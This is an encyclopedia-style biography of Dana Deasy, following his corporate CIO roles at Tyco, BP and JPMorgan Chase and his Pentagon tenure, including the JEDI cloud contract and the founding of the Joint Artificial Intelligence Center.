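# Dana Deasy: career from corporate technology chief to Pentagon Chief Information Officer

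## Corporate technology posts, from Rockwell to JPMorgan Chase

Dana Deasy is an American technology executive who served as Chief Information Officer of the US Department of Defense from May 2018 to January 2021. Before that, he spent almost four decades in private industry, much of it running information technology for large companies. He took a similar job at the aircraft maker Boeing around the start of 2025.

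A chief information officer (CIO) is the executive responsible for an organisation's computer systems and the money it spends on them. In a large company, that includes technology employees and contractors, suppliers that may do more of the work than the staff, and the programs that run the payroll, take orders or schedule a refinery. How much of this a CIO controls varies widely. A big company's divisions often have their own CIOs, budgets and suppliers, and the company-wide CIO may have little say over them. Most of Deasy's corporate jobs centred on this problem.

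| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Rockwell Space Systems Division, rising to director of information management | Not on record |
| Invetech, director of information systems | Not on record |
| General Motors Locomotive Group, CIO | Start not on record; until about 1999 |
| Siemens, CIO for the Americas | 1999 to 2003 |
| Tyco International, first corporate CIO | August 2003 to 2006 |
| General Motors North America, CIO | May 2006 to September 2007 |
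| BP, first global CIO | Late 2007 to 2013 |
| JPMorgan Chase, global CIO | December 2013 to 2017 |

### Rockwell, General Motors and Siemens

The press release in which Tyco (2003) announced Deasy's appointment is the best source for his early career and gives a fuller job history than his later official biographies. Deasy held several positions at Rockwell's space division, the last as director of information management, supporting the company's work on the space shuttle. He was also director of information systems at Invetech, then CIO of General Motors' locomotive business, and joined Siemens in 1999.

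That last date is the only firm one before 2003. *Dana Deasy*, a one-page Department of Defense biography from his Pentagon years, mentions Rockwell without a date and omits Invetech and the locomotive job. *New DOD CIO Dana Deasy Looks to the Mission*, a May 2018 article from the military communications association AFCEA, credited him with almost 37 years in private industry, which would mean he started around 1981.

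Sources disagree about which university awarded which of Deasy's degrees. Tyco listed a bachelor's in business administration from the University of Southern California and an MBA from National University in San Diego. The speaker notes in the McIntire School of Commerce's *Enterprise Systems Integration* (2004), a conference programme from the following March, reverse the two universities. Tyco's version is more detailed and probably correct.

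In those years, General Motors' group CIO, Ralph Szygenda, outsourced about 90 percent of the company's technology work and then placed a CIO inside each business, according to the trade magazine Baseline. Deasy's locomotive post appears to have been one of these CIO positions. Tyco credited him with building a new technology organisation there that "significantly reduced IT cost", but gave no figure. At Siemens he led 20 CIOs across the Americas, with combined budgets of more than $600 million a year.

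### Tyco, and General Motors again

In 2003, Tyco International was recovering from an accounting scandal. Its many products included fire alarms, valves, medical devices and undersea cables. Edward Breen, the new chief executive, wanted the head office to run what had been a loose holding company. He created the post of corporate CIO for this purpose, and Deasy started that August.

Deasy found that Tyco had never joined up its systems. InformationWeek reported in 2004 that the company had 140 separate networks, 200 data centres and, in North America alone, more than 500 payroll systems. Three of the five divisions had no CIO, so he started by hiring them. He wanted shared networks, fewer data centres and a single staff directory for 260,000 employees, while the divisions went on running their own businesses. He did not plan to force every division onto one enterprise resource planning (ERP)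 system, the software that ties together a company's finance, purchasing and stock.

*Tyco's IT Turnaround* (Greenemeier, 2004) put the saving from pooled purchasing of software and other technology at $75 million by the summer of 2004. Deasy called this his greatest success so far, and the figure appears to be his own. Work on the networks and data centres still had to be finished by 2006, when Tyco expected to start buying companies again. Instead, Tyco broke itself up and no longer needed a global CIO, according to CIO Australia. The General Motors job came up soon after.

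Szygenda recruited Deasy back to General Motors, this time as CIO for North America. He held the post for about 16 months, from May 2006 to September 14, 2007, though CIO Australia, which gives those dates, called it an 18-month tenure. The big event in General Motors' technology at the time was the end of a ten-year contract, worth $30.6 billion in all, with the services company EDS. The carmaker had opened the replacement contracts to bids in February 2006, according to CIO Insight's *GM Outsourcing Overhaul, 1 Year Later* (2007). That was three months before Deasy arrived, so the credit for the bidding belongs to Szygenda. Deasy did see up close what happens when a very large customer puts most of its technology work out to tender at once, and three years later he ran the same kind of tender at BP.

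### BP: the overhaul

A search firm working for BP called Deasy while he was at General Motors. Before the move, CIO Australia wrote that he would start in London on October 1, 2007, reporting to BP's finance chief, Byron Grote. A later account implies that he started in November.

That later account, InformationWeek's *Global CIO* column of early 2010, is also the fullest description of what he did at BP. The column is admiring and relies heavily on an interview with Deasy, who supplied most of its figures. They deserve attention because they are unusually specific, but they also warrant some caution, as does any executive's account of a turnaround.

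In March 2008 BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, told his 500 most senior managers that the company was "a serial underperformer", and a Morgan Stanley analyst told the same meeting that without rapid change BP would not exist in its current form in four or five years. Hayward wanted fewer layers of management and smaller corporate staffs. By then Deasy had committed BP's technology division to a three-year plan to cut $800 million from a $3 billion budget, halve the number of suppliers, and reduce the 8,500 applications in use worldwide. He says his team finished in two years, although BP was still cutting applications in 2010.

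The first obstacle was that BP, according to Deasy, did not know it was spending $3 billion on IT or that 4,200 people worked in it, because each business had run its own technology. He responded by taking charge of all the people and spending at once, so that he would have enough control of the organisation to redesign it. He called this "a little draconian" and says he knew from the start that it was the wrong model for the long run.

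Under the long-run model, each business unit's CIO went back to working for the head of that business and also reported to Deasy. The CIOs' first duty was to help the business earn new revenue, and their second was to push it towards standard, shared services that kept costs down. Dual reporting is meant to avoid the common problems of a central department that does not understand the business and local departments that each buy the same thing separately.

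Between those two stages, Deasy turned to staffing. He replaced 80 percent of his direct reports within 11 months and a quarter of the managers one level down within the first year. He hired IBM to assess the top 1,000 employees, and BP learned that it was short of skills in project management, supplier management, and architecture (designing how systems fit together). BP opened an internal academy in 2009 to teach those three subjects, and more than 400 staff had completed its certification by early 2010.

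About 45 percent of the original 4,200 workers were contractors. BP cut about 1,000 contractor positions, which left a workforce of 3,200, about 27 percent of them contractors. BP had roughly 2,300 employees of its own in this workforce both before and after, so the whole net reduction fell on contractors. The upheaval among employees was over who held the jobs.

### BP: suppliers and prices

BP's 20 largest suppliers received only 30 percent of its spending, and the rest was spread across what Deasy called "a huge tail" of others. Reports differ on how many suppliers there were. Deasy told InformationWeek that his team stopped counting at around 2,200, while Computer Weekly's *How BP made its supplier ecosystem work*, a report of a talk he gave at a conference in London, gives the number as 3,000. The lower number fits better with BP's description of dropping 1,200 suppliers as a cut of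 about half.

In 2009 BP put 65 percent of its yearly technology spending, about $1.5 billion, out to bid again. These figures probably refer to the budget after it had fallen by $800 million, from $3 billion to $2.2 billion, since 65 percent of the smaller budget is a little over $1.4 billion, while 65 percent of the original is nearly $2 billion. Computer Weekly applies the 65 percent to the full $3 billion and gives the year as 2008, which may be a garbled version of the same fact.

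BP consolidated its suppliers most sharply in application development and maintenance, the work of writing business software and keeping it running. InformationWeek reported that BP had about 50 suppliers for this work, while Deasy told Oil IT Journal, in *ADAM changes @ BP*, that it had "in excess of 40" with more than 80 contracts. The five that remained were Accenture, IBM, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro. IBM, which had also assessed BP's staff, said its contract was the largest of the five.

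Here, at least, a second source confirms the consolidation. TCS, the Tata company, announced its selection on August 26, 2009, and described a 12-month programme at BP to consolidate vendors for this kind of work. The announcement gives no figure for savings.

Using fewer suppliers created new problems. The old suppliers had mostly refused to talk to each other for fear of losing business. With fewer competitors, the new ones were under less pressure to perform well. Deasy responded by setting up a regular meeting, which he named the Captain's Table, where BP reviewed contracts and performance with all of them together. By the time of the London talk, HP and T-Systems had joined the five main providers, and BP expected all seven chief executives to attend for a week. Depending on a handful of companies was also a risk. In an exercise called "City Down", BP rehearsed the loss of an entire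 Indian city from which its suppliers delivered many services. Deasy admitted that his own supplier managers were perhaps the hardest people to win over, and that BP had underestimated how long it would take to explain the changes.

Finally, Deasy set out to change what the businesses asked for. With oil possibly heading for $30 a barrel, he reasoned that pressing suppliers for lower prices would save only so much. His department began sending each business unit a one-page bill, in ordinary business language, for every service it used. At first the units could do little about the cost. By the end of 2009 BP planned to offer them tiers of service at different prices, since the new contracts obliged suppliers to quote for several levels. A unit that could accept a slower help desk could then pay less. Telecoms and help desks came early, and data centres were next.

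### Did the savings last?

Only one of the savings figures from BP describes money already saved when Deasy gave it.

| Amount | Where it was to come from | Status in early 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| $800 million | The overall $3 billion IT budget | Achieved, by Deasy's account |
| $900 million over five years | The 2009 rebid of supplier contracts | Forecast |
| $500 million over five years | The application contracts alone | Forecast; apparently part of the $900 million |
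| $20 million in 2010 | Business units choosing cheaper tiers | Forecast |

These figures overlap, so they should not be added together, and they are hard to reconcile. Computer Weekly treats the $800 million as a yearly reduction and attributes most of it to the changes in sourcing. Yet the forecast of $900 million over five years is only $180 million a year. Both can be true if the forecast counts only savings still to come, or if "sourcing" also includes the thousand contractors, but Deasy's published remarks do not settle the question. Some of the reduction might have happened anyway, because these were recession years and few oil companies were letting their technology budgets grow.

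Shortly after the InformationWeek interview, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people. The disaster had cost BP more than $40 billion by 2013, and the company sold many of its assets to pay for it. A smaller technology budget after 2010 would therefore be weak evidence that Deasy's methods worked.

The later evidence is indirect. Taft (2014), in *IBM Leverages Analytics for Smarter IT Wins Worldwide*, reported that BP chose IBM again in 2014 to run its business applications and support the service desk for 60,000 employees, so at least one of the main supplier relationships outlasted Deasy's time there. A few weeks later Schaps (2014), in *BP to Cut 30% of its Upstream IT Staff*, quoted a source who expected about 30 percent of IT jobs to go, mainly in the exploration and production division. The cuts could mean that costs had risen again, or equally that a shrinking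 company needed fewer people. BP attributed them to a general review of support services. Neither report gives a figure for total technology spending, so the five-year forecast remains unconfirmed.

The trade magazine CIO (2012) put Deasy in its Hall of Fame in May 2012, one of nine people that year, including his counterpart at Shell. The magazine had started the list in 1997 and had admitted 64 people by then. The International Association of Outsourcing Professionals added him to its own hall of fame in 2013, and his Pentagon biography also lists a "Transformational CIO" award from 2017. These honours show how Deasy's peers regarded him, but they are weak evidence about financial results, since the magazine's stated test was influence on the profession.

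### JPMorgan Chase

By 2013 Deasy was also running procurement and property for BP. JPMorgan Chase (2013) announced on October 8 that he would become its CIO in December, responsible for technology across all its businesses worldwide. The bank had been searching for a CIO since May, when Guy Chiarello left after about five years in the job, according to Fox Business' *JPMorgan Ends CIO Search, Taps Deasy From BP*. Mike Ashworth, a 27-year veteran who had filled in during the search, became Deasy's deputy and took charge of technology for the consumer bank.

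Deasy had never worked in banking before JPMorgan Chase hired him. Bank Systems & Technology's *JPMorgan Chase Names Former BP Exec Its New CIO* attributed his appeal to his experience with troubled companies. The bank had just paid $920 million in fines over the "London whale" trading losses and faced a possible $11 billion settlement over mortgage bonds.

This was the largest technology operation he had run. His Pentagon biography lists a budget of more than $9 billion and over 40,000 technologists, while AFCEA lists the 2016 budget as $9.5 billion. The budget was about three times BP's technology spending when Deasy joined BP, and the staff was nearly ten times as large.

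In 2014, Deasy's first full year at the bank, intruders obtained the personal information of 76 million households in one of the largest data breaches any bank had suffered. CIO Dive links the breach to the bank's later decisions to allocate $600 million to cybersecurity in 2016 and to work with seven other large banks against financial cybercrime. It is hard to say how much of the response was Deasy's. AFCEA credits him with unspecified "cybersecurity measures", but Fox Business' *J.P. Morgan Chase Operating Chief Matthew Zames Leaving Bank* shows that Zames, the chief operating officer, had overall responsibility for both cybersecurity and technology, so the spending is best treated as the bank's decision.

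Two other changes are more closely tied to Deasy. CIO Dive, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, credits him with moving the bank's programmers to Agile development, in which small teams release software in short cycles rather than at the end of a long project. Under him the bank also began using the public cloud, computing capacity rented from an outside provider, in March 2017. This was a significant step for a bank with strict obligations over its data, but it came only months before he left, and its results came under his successor. AFCEA also lists machine learning among the changes, without details. The bank was automating routine work as well, and Zames's letter to shareholders forecast that software bots would handle 1.7 million requests in 2017, many of them for access to systems.

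Deasy's published record at JPMorgan Chase covers the size of the job and a few decisions. Unlike his record at BP, it includes no before-and-after budget and no count of suppliers or applications.

He retired from the bank in 2017, and Lori Beer, from his own organisation, succeeded him. Zarya (2016), in *J.P. Morgan Just Made This Woman CIO of Its Corporate and Investment*, had described Beer's promotion to run technology for the investment bank, a post in which she reported to Deasy. According to AFCEA, Deasy was spending his retirement hiking in North Carolina with his wife when the White House called about the Pentagon.

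## Appointment and powers as Pentagon CIO

When Deasy retired from JPMorgan Chase in September 2017, the Department of Defense had gone seven months without a permanent CIO. Terry Halvorsen had left that February and later joined Samsung, according to Federal News Network. John Zangardi and then Essye Miller served as acting CIO.

The Pentagon announced Deasy's appointment, his first job in government, on April 5, 2018. Defense One's *Dana Deasy tapped to be DOD's new CIO* (2018) describes it as one of several Trump administration moves to put industry executives into senior defence jobs. A week earlier, Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary of defense, had explained that he wanted people who had "managed risk and demonstrated at scale how to deal with risk". He had some 500 separate cloud projects to bring under control. Deasy was sworn in on May 7, according to Cronk's *DoD's New Chief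 Information Officer Takes Oath* (2018).

By then, Congress had passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2018, the yearly law that sets defence policy. Section 909 made the CIO a presidential appointee subject to Senate confirmation and gave the post new powers over budgets and technical standards, effective January 1, 2019.

Deasy did not strictly need the Senate's approval to stay in the job. Section 909, as reproduced in the U.S. Code (2017), let whoever held the job on that date stay on without a new appointment. But Air & Space Forces Magazine (2019) described confirmation as a condition of keeping the post, and some later coverage called Deasy the "acting" CIO. James Inhofe, the committee's chairman, correctly explained in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nominations* (2019) that the law allowed Deasy to continue, but President Trump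 wanted a confirmed CIO anyway.

Trump announced Deasy's nomination on June 25, 2019, while Deasy was having breakfast with reporters. Deasy told them the paperwork had taken six months, Federal Times (2019) reported. His confirmation hearing was on October 29. On December 19 the Senate approved Deasy and two other Pentagon nominees together, without debate, according to the Congressional Record (2019). Deasy left on January 20, 2021, the day the administration changed, after 32 months in the job, the last 13 as a confirmed official.

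### What the CIO controlled

Federal Times put the Pentagon's annual IT spending at about $47 billion, roughly five times JPMorgan Chase's. Deasy did not control most of that money. At the hearing, Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, said that critics had often called the CIO function "weak and ineffective", and that this had marginalized it.

The U.S. Code's *Chief Information Officer* (2018) lists broad policy and oversight duties for the Pentagon CIO, covering the radio spectrum, nuclear command and control systems, and precision navigation and timing (in practice largely GPS). The CIO was also responsible for satellite communications and cybersecurity. The statute gave the CIO direct control over only two organisations: the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the department's shared networks, and the part of the National Security Agency that protects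 government information.

In other areas, Deasy shared the work with other officials. His written replies before the hearing, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. Dana Deasy* (2019), give the fullest account of who did what.

| Area | The CIO's part | Who had the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Cybersecurity policy and review of cyber budgets | The Principal Cyber Advisor oversaw Cyber Command |
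| Buying technology | Architecture, standards and requirements | The acquisition under secretary ran the purchasing system and its rules |
| New technology | Fielding it and fitting it into existing systems | The research under secretary handled research, prototypes and pilots |
| Business systems | Largely excluded by a 2018 amendment | The Chief Management Officer |
| Systems of the armed services | Policy, standards and budget review | Each service trained and equipped its own forces |

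Deasy told the senators that the boundaries between the CIO's responsibilities and those of the cyber and acquisition officials needed no change. A nominee has good reason to be tactful about colleagues, so this is weak evidence that the arrangement worked. However, he supported a proposal before Congress to return oversight of business systems to the CIO.

The biggest difference from private industry was that the armed services had their own CIOs, who worked for their respective services. Deasy described them as "key partners" whom he met every week. Unlike at BP, he could not take charge of all their staff and spending.

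Section 909 did let the CIO apply pressure through technical standards and budget certification. No military department or defence agency may develop or buy information technology that fails to meet the CIO's standards.

### How budget certification works

Certification happens before the department's budget reaches Congress, in this order:

1. The military departments and defence agencies send the CIO their proposed budgets for everything in the CIO's area. They must do this before the proposals go to the Comptroller, the Pentagon's chief financial officer, and must include the later years of their spending plans as well as the coming one.
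2. The CIO reviews each proposal and decides whether it is adequate. By January 31 the CIO sends the Secretary of Defense comments on all of them and a certification stating which ones pass.
3. By March 31 the Secretary reports to Congress every budget that the CIO refused to certify, and explains how the department proposes to fix it.

The CIO cannot stop or move money by withholding certification, but doing so forces the Secretary to explain an underfunded programme to Congress, which most officials would rather avoid. Deasy called the ability to withhold certification one of his most effective tools.

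He first used the power on the fiscal 2020 budget, only weeks after it took effect, and certified that the budget gave his areas enough. The committee then asked whether any part of the department had changed its proposals as a result. Deasy replied with three increases:

- $268 million more for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the unit under his own office that was to bring AI into military use
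- $242 million more for cybersecurity
- $7 million more to address a shortage of cyber staff, through a special personnel system for them

These amounts total $517 million, or about 1 percent of yearly technology spending. They show where the money went, but they don't establish that certification changed how it was allocated. Deasy did not name any service or agency that had revised its budget under pressure from him, and more than half of the total went to a centre that the Pentagon's leadership already wanted to expand.

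Deasy's office also wrote planning guidance on what the services should fund, which may have mattered as much as certifying their budget proposals. He wanted to issue it earlier in the budget cycle, when the services' plans were easier to change. By the time a proposal is ready for certification, a service has already made most of its choices.

### The Digital Modernization Strategy

Deasy wanted the budgets to follow the priorities in the Digital Modernization Strategy, which the Pentagon published in July 2019. Its four main parts were cloud computing, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, and the command, control and communications systems that commanders use to direct forces. In June, he had told reporters that members of Congress were asking him about each of these separately, and that he thought someone needed to explain how they fitted together.

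Cloud came first because the other three depended on it. For example, machine learning needs large amounts of data in one place, and the department kept its data in many systems that did not connect. Deasy told the hearing about a visit to Afghanistan, where he watched an operator use one system to look at an adversary, another to decide what to do, and a third to locate American assets.

Much of the strategy dealt with overdue upgrades. Deasy wrote that the department had put them off during more than a decade of fighting insurgents, and had accepted security risks that seemed manageable against such opponents but looked "untenable" against China or Russia. He also told Senator Joe Manchin that data breaches tended to start with smaller contractors two or more levels down the supply chain, and that the department would have to send in independent assessors instead of letting suppliers assess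 their own security.

Deasy also had to fix problems in his own office. Almost 60 percent of its staff answered a survey in late 2018, and their complaints included unstable leadership and a shortage of government personnel. He brought in a new management team and reorganised the office. He reported that its results in the 2019 government-wide employee survey improved in every area, but gave no scores.

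### JEDI: what the Pentagon wanted to buy

The strategy's first part depended heavily on one contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI). JEDI was to be a general-purpose commercial cloud for the whole department, holding unclassified, secret and top secret data and reaching troops in the field. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020), the Pentagon asked for bids on July 26, 2018, for a contract that would go to one company, from which the department would order services as needed, up to $10 billion over ten years.

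The plan to award the contract to a single company drew the most opposition. Two Republican congressmen, Steve Womack and Tom Cole, argued that it went against industry practice and acquisition standards, and that some requirements seemed written to favour one bidder. Most people took that bidder to be Amazon, the largest cloud company. Oracle made a similar complaint about the requirements and challenged the terms before the Government Accountability Office and then in federal court, losing both times. The Accountability Office dismissed a protest from IBM.

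The Pentagon's contracting officer concluded that a single award would bring better terms, and that running several contracts would cost more than it was worth. There is still a good general case for using several suppliers, because they compete on price after the contract is signed and a customer that depends on one of them will find it expensive to leave.

Deasy replied to the critics that the department would use several clouds in any case. JEDI would be used alongside an office-software contract, an existing DISA cloud called milCloud 2.0, and smaller clouds built for particular purposes. He said the Pentagon would learn from JEDI and then consider hiring another general-purpose provider for unclassified work, but he gave no date.

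That answered only part of the objection. The other clouds did different jobs, so the department would still have depended on one company for general-purpose computing for years. The Afghan example also answers it only partly. It shows a need for shared data, but several suppliers could in principle provide that if their systems worked together.

### Deasy's part in JEDI, and the award to Microsoft

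JEDI was under way when Deasy arrived. He described his role as adding a private-sector view, guiding the wider cloud strategy, keeping Congress informed, and advising the Secretary and deputy secretary. He was "not directly involved" in evaluating bids.

"Adviser" is accurate but understates Deasy's position. According to the Inspector General, his office oversaw the programme office that managed JEDI. Deasy told the hearing that one of the first things he did at the Pentagon was to review the strategy and how the request for bids was being prepared. The request went out 11 weeks after he was sworn in. He did not originate the single award, but he had an opportunity to argue against it and later defended it.

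By mid-2019 only Amazon and Microsoft were still competing for the contract. In July, Trump, who had often attacked Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said he would look closely at it. The Washington Times (2019) reported on October 22 that Mark Esper, the new defense secretary, had begun a review but then withdrawn because of a conflict of interest, leaving the decision to his deputy, David Norquist. On October 25 the Pentagon chose Microsoft.

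Four days after the JEDI award, senators from both parties asked Deasy about it at his confirmation hearing. He said the department had found about 50 civil servants with cloud computing expertise, split them into teams that could not see each other's work, and kept their names secret. When Senator Angus King asked about political pressure, Deasy said he was "very confident" that nobody outside, including the White House, had influenced the teams, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Tech Chief Defends Integrity of JEDI Award* (2019).

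Two of his answers that day seem to conflict. He told Reed that he had never revealed the winner to the Secretary or the deputy secretary. But Breaking Defense quotes him telling the committee that the evaluators brought him their decision, and that he then informed "the deputy and the secretary of the decision taken". Perhaps he told them only that the teams had reached a decision and did not name the company.

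### Amazon's challenge and the Inspector General

Amazon sued, and in a statement carried by Good Morning America it alleged "clear deficiencies, errors, and unmistakable bias" in the evaluation. On February 13, 2020, the Court of Federal Claims ordered the Pentagon to stop work on JEDI. The judge found that Amazon would probably be able to show that the department had evaluated one part of Microsoft's bid incorrectly.

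The Inspector General reported in April, after more than 80 interviews, that the single award was lawful and reasonable, the requirements were reasonable, and the selection process followed the rules. The report did not examine whether Microsoft should have won.

On political influence, the report supports Deasy's account of the evaluators. They told investigators that they had felt no pressure, and the White House and even senior Pentagon officials did not know most of their names. A defence official quoted by Courthouse News said afterwards that the report should put an end to "corporate-driven attacks" on the staff who ran the competition. But the Inspector General could not establish what senior officials and the White House had said to each other about JEDI, because Pentagon lawyers, citing a presidential privilege, had told several witnesses not to answer questions about contacts with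 the White House.

The report also found that, after the award, the department had improperly given Amazon confidential information about Microsoft's bid. Investigators upheld ethics complaints against two officials, one accused of working on JEDI while negotiating a job with Amazon and the other of working on it while holding a financial interest in Microsoft. None of the complaints they investigated was about Deasy.

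The Pentagon re-examined the bids and confirmed Microsoft as the winner in September 2020, but the lawsuit continued. On July 6, 2021, almost six months after Deasy left, the department cancelled JEDI, saying the contract no longer met its needs. In December 2022, it awarded the replacement contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete for individual orders under a shared ceiling of $9 billion.

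The department eventually abandoned the single award, as critics had wanted, but that does not prove they were right from the start. Choosing several winners might have led to fewer lawsuits, but by 2021 the department had three more years of experience with cloud computing, and the market had changed. The delay is beyond dispute. In October 2019 Deasy called the enterprise cloud the most significant opportunity the department had failed to take, and that was still true when he left.

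### Networks, remote work and spectrum

Deasy's clearest use of his authority over DISA was to pause the rollout of the Joint Regional Security Stacks, shared sets of firewalls and monitoring equipment meant to replace the separate defences of individual bases. He told the Senate committee that he had paused it until the stacks were reliable enough. In the annual report for fiscal 2018, the Pentagon's director of operational testing had recommended a halt because the equipment was not helping network defenders to stop realistic attacks. Given that independent finding, the pause looks sound, though not especially quick.

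In March 2020 the department sent much of its office workforce home because of the pandemic and quickly set up a temporary system for chat, video meetings and shared files, built on Microsoft Teams. Deasy told reporters that April that the system already had more than 900,000 accounts, with as many as 250,000 activated in a single day. The Inspector General's review a year later found that many employees had trouble connecting in the first weeks, partly because some parts of the department had never tested whether their systems could support so many people working from home.

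Deasy had to weigh the military's need for radio spectrum against that of phone companies, which wanted to use military radar frequencies for 5G mobile networks. Traditionally, the military vacated a band and moved its equipment elsewhere. Deasy told the senators that relying on this alone was "unsustainable" and that the two sides should share frequencies, using technology that lets each transmit when the other does not need the frequency. He added that equipment able to do this at home would also help forces cope with crowded or jammed frequencies in combat.

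In August 2020 the White House and the Pentagon agreed to open 100 megahertz of mid-band spectrum to commercial 5G, with the military keeping access in certain places and circumstances. Companies later bid about $22.5 billion for it at auction. From 2019 the department was also choosing bases for 5G trials. The research under secretary led that work, and Deasy's office was to take over when the technology was ready for general use.

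## The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Deasy's views on military AI

On June 27, 2018, seven weeks after Deasy was sworn in, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan ordered him to set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the military's first central organisation for AI. Its job was to get AI into use faster, spread it across the department and coordinate existing projects.

The idea for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center predated Deasy's appointment. GovAI's *JAIC* traces it to October 2016, when the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon's leaders, recommended a central, well-funded organisation for applied AI. The Defense Department later put the center's cost at $1.7 billion over several years, according to Futurism.

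Placing the centre under the CIO was not an obvious choice. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) noted that Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research, was a far more prominent advocate of AI but had no clear role in the centre. Still, the choice was reasonable because the centre was meant to field existing technology, and Deasy already oversaw cloud computing and technical standards.

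Deasy had 30 days to propose the first projects. Around the end of November he announced at an industry event that the JAIC was "up and running and open for business". Cronk (2018) reported in *Artificial intelligence experts address getting capabilities to warfighters* that the center had nearly 30 staff.

### Project Maven as the model

The JAIC's model was Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in surveillance video. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), the April memo that founded the project, described the department's earlier AI work as "tentative steps". In his written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2018), Deasy credited Maven with producing a first set of data and tools, along with templates that the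 JAIC could reuse for buying and testing AI.

Maven was also the department's most disputed AI project. Google was withdrawing from it because employees objected that the software could help target drone strikes. Patrick Shanahan called for a "strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety" in the first paragraph of his memo, and Breaking Defense linked that wording to the dispute.

Deputy Secretary Shanahan intended Maven to move into the JAIC and become its first big project. Maven stayed with the Pentagon's intelligence officials, but Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run it for two years, became the JAIC's first director. He is not related to the deputy secretary.

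### How the JAIC differed from DARPA and the services

Several parts of the department already worked on AI. Deasy and Lisa Porter, Griffin's deputy, explained to the House subcommittee in December 2018 how the work was divided, and Deasy also described the services' role in his written answers to the Senate a year later.

| Organisation | Main role in AI |
|---|---|
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | Long-term research, such as systems that can explain their conclusions or learn from less data |
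| Defense Innovation Unit | Finding commercial products and testing them, usually within two years |
| JAIC | Putting AI that already works into daily use, then spreading it |
| Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines | Their own AI research, AI in their own weapons, and training |

DARPA had much more money for its part of the work. Porter said it would spend $2 billion over five years on its main AI campaign. The JAIC was supposed to test what the researchers produced and tell them quickly what failed. Deasy said that when he arrived from the private sector, he most noticed the department's "clock speed", meaning how long it took to adopt or drop a technology.

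### The $15 million rule

In his memo, Shanahan told the services and agencies to coordinate with the CIO on every AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year. For comparison, Google's first Maven contract was worth $9 million.

Deasy told the House subcommittee that the JAIC would not control how the services carried out their AI projects, or the money for them. It would coordinate large projects by getting them to use common tools, manage their data well, test rigorously and follow shared technical standards. Some early coverage suggested more control, with Futurism writing that the JAIC would house the department's 600 or so AI projects. Deasy expected the JAIC to take on a greater role "over time, when properly resourced".

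Deasy also doubted the count. He said that some of the hundreds of projects were closer to business analytics than to machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following a programmer's rules.

Two independent reviews found this arrangement too weak. Danielle Tarraf and colleagues at the research organisation RAND concluded in *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the department had not given the JAIC the authority, the money or the visibility into other AI projects that it needed. The JAIC had asked for the review, which makes the study's criticism of the department more credible, though the JAIC also stood to gain from a finding that it had too little power.

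The Inspector General reported in mid-2020, two years after the memo, that the JAIC still lacked a standard definition of AI and a reliable way to count the department's AI projects. This was a basic gap, because it is hard to coordinate projects without a list of them.

### National and Component Mission Initiatives

The JAIC divided its work into two kinds of project. National Mission Initiatives tackled urgent problems that no single service could solve. The JAIC ran these with teams of its own staff and experts on loan from elsewhere in the department. Component Mission Initiatives tackled problems specific to one service or agency, which ran the project itself while the JAIC supplied tools, cloud computing, advice and industry contacts.

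Deasy listed four early initiatives in December 2018: analysing surveillance imagery, predicting equipment faults, responding to disasters, and detecting intruders on military networks. Each had to be useful in itself and produce data and software for the next project. By March 2019, General Shanahan was describing only two of them, fault prediction and disaster relief, as the JAIC's first National Mission Initiatives, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021).

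Disaster relief had the advantage of drawing almost no objections. Deasy called it an "inspiring" mission that could bring in companies, universities, charities and allies. The Defense Innovation Unit had already run a public contest for software that recognises objects in overhead images, and used the winning entry after Hurricane Florence to find flooded areas and blocked roads.

### Predicting engine faults in H-60 helicopters

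The first fault-prediction project was for the H-60, the helicopter family that includes the Army's Black Hawk. Deasy gave three reasons for starting there: the Army and its special operations units had enough data to train algorithms, it would be easy to measure whether the project paid for itself, and Defense Secretary James Mattis had told the services to keep more of their equipment ready.

Crews usually replace a part on a fixed schedule or after it breaks. Predictive maintenance tries to catch the fault in between, generally in four steps:

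1. Engineers gather readings from sensors on the aircraft, together with its repair records.
2. They match the two, so that an algorithm can learn which readings tend to come before a particular fault.
3. They test the algorithm on past cases that it has not seen.
4. Maintenance crews receive its warnings, inspect the aircraft and decide what to repair.

The JAIC began by trying to detect one type of helicopter engine failure. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked Deasy what "demonstrable improvements" had resulted. In October 2019 he replied in writing that the first results from Special Operations Command were "promising", but he gave no figures. A useful answer would have included how many faults the system caught and how many false alarms it raised, since a false alarm can ground a working helicopter.

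The Defense Innovation Unit told senators in March 2019 that its own system could cut unscheduled maintenance on other aircraft, by 28 percent across six subsystems of the E-3 radar plane and by more than 32 percent across ten subsystems of the C-5 transport. These early estimates of potential savings are of little use for the H-60, which has different engines and data.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in December 2022 that the military services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance and did not consistently track its results.

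Deasy gave a more concrete example from office work, a tool the JAIC had built to check certain forms for compliance. The department's management office estimated that it would save tens of thousands of staff hours. That figure was also a forecast, but the tool was already in use.

### What stood in the way

Deasy's written answers to the Senate named four obstacles to military AI: talent, data, culture and budgeting.

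Deasy told the House subcommittee that the department should build a workforce of several thousand people with AI skills. He said there was a "critical shortfall" in both the existing workforce and the supply of recruits. The JAIC planned to pair ten skilled people from the services with experienced data scientists, then send them back to their services to teach others. Deasy also wanted schools to introduce computational thinking in the middle grades and the services to create a career track for computer scientists, though neither measure could help the JAIC for years.

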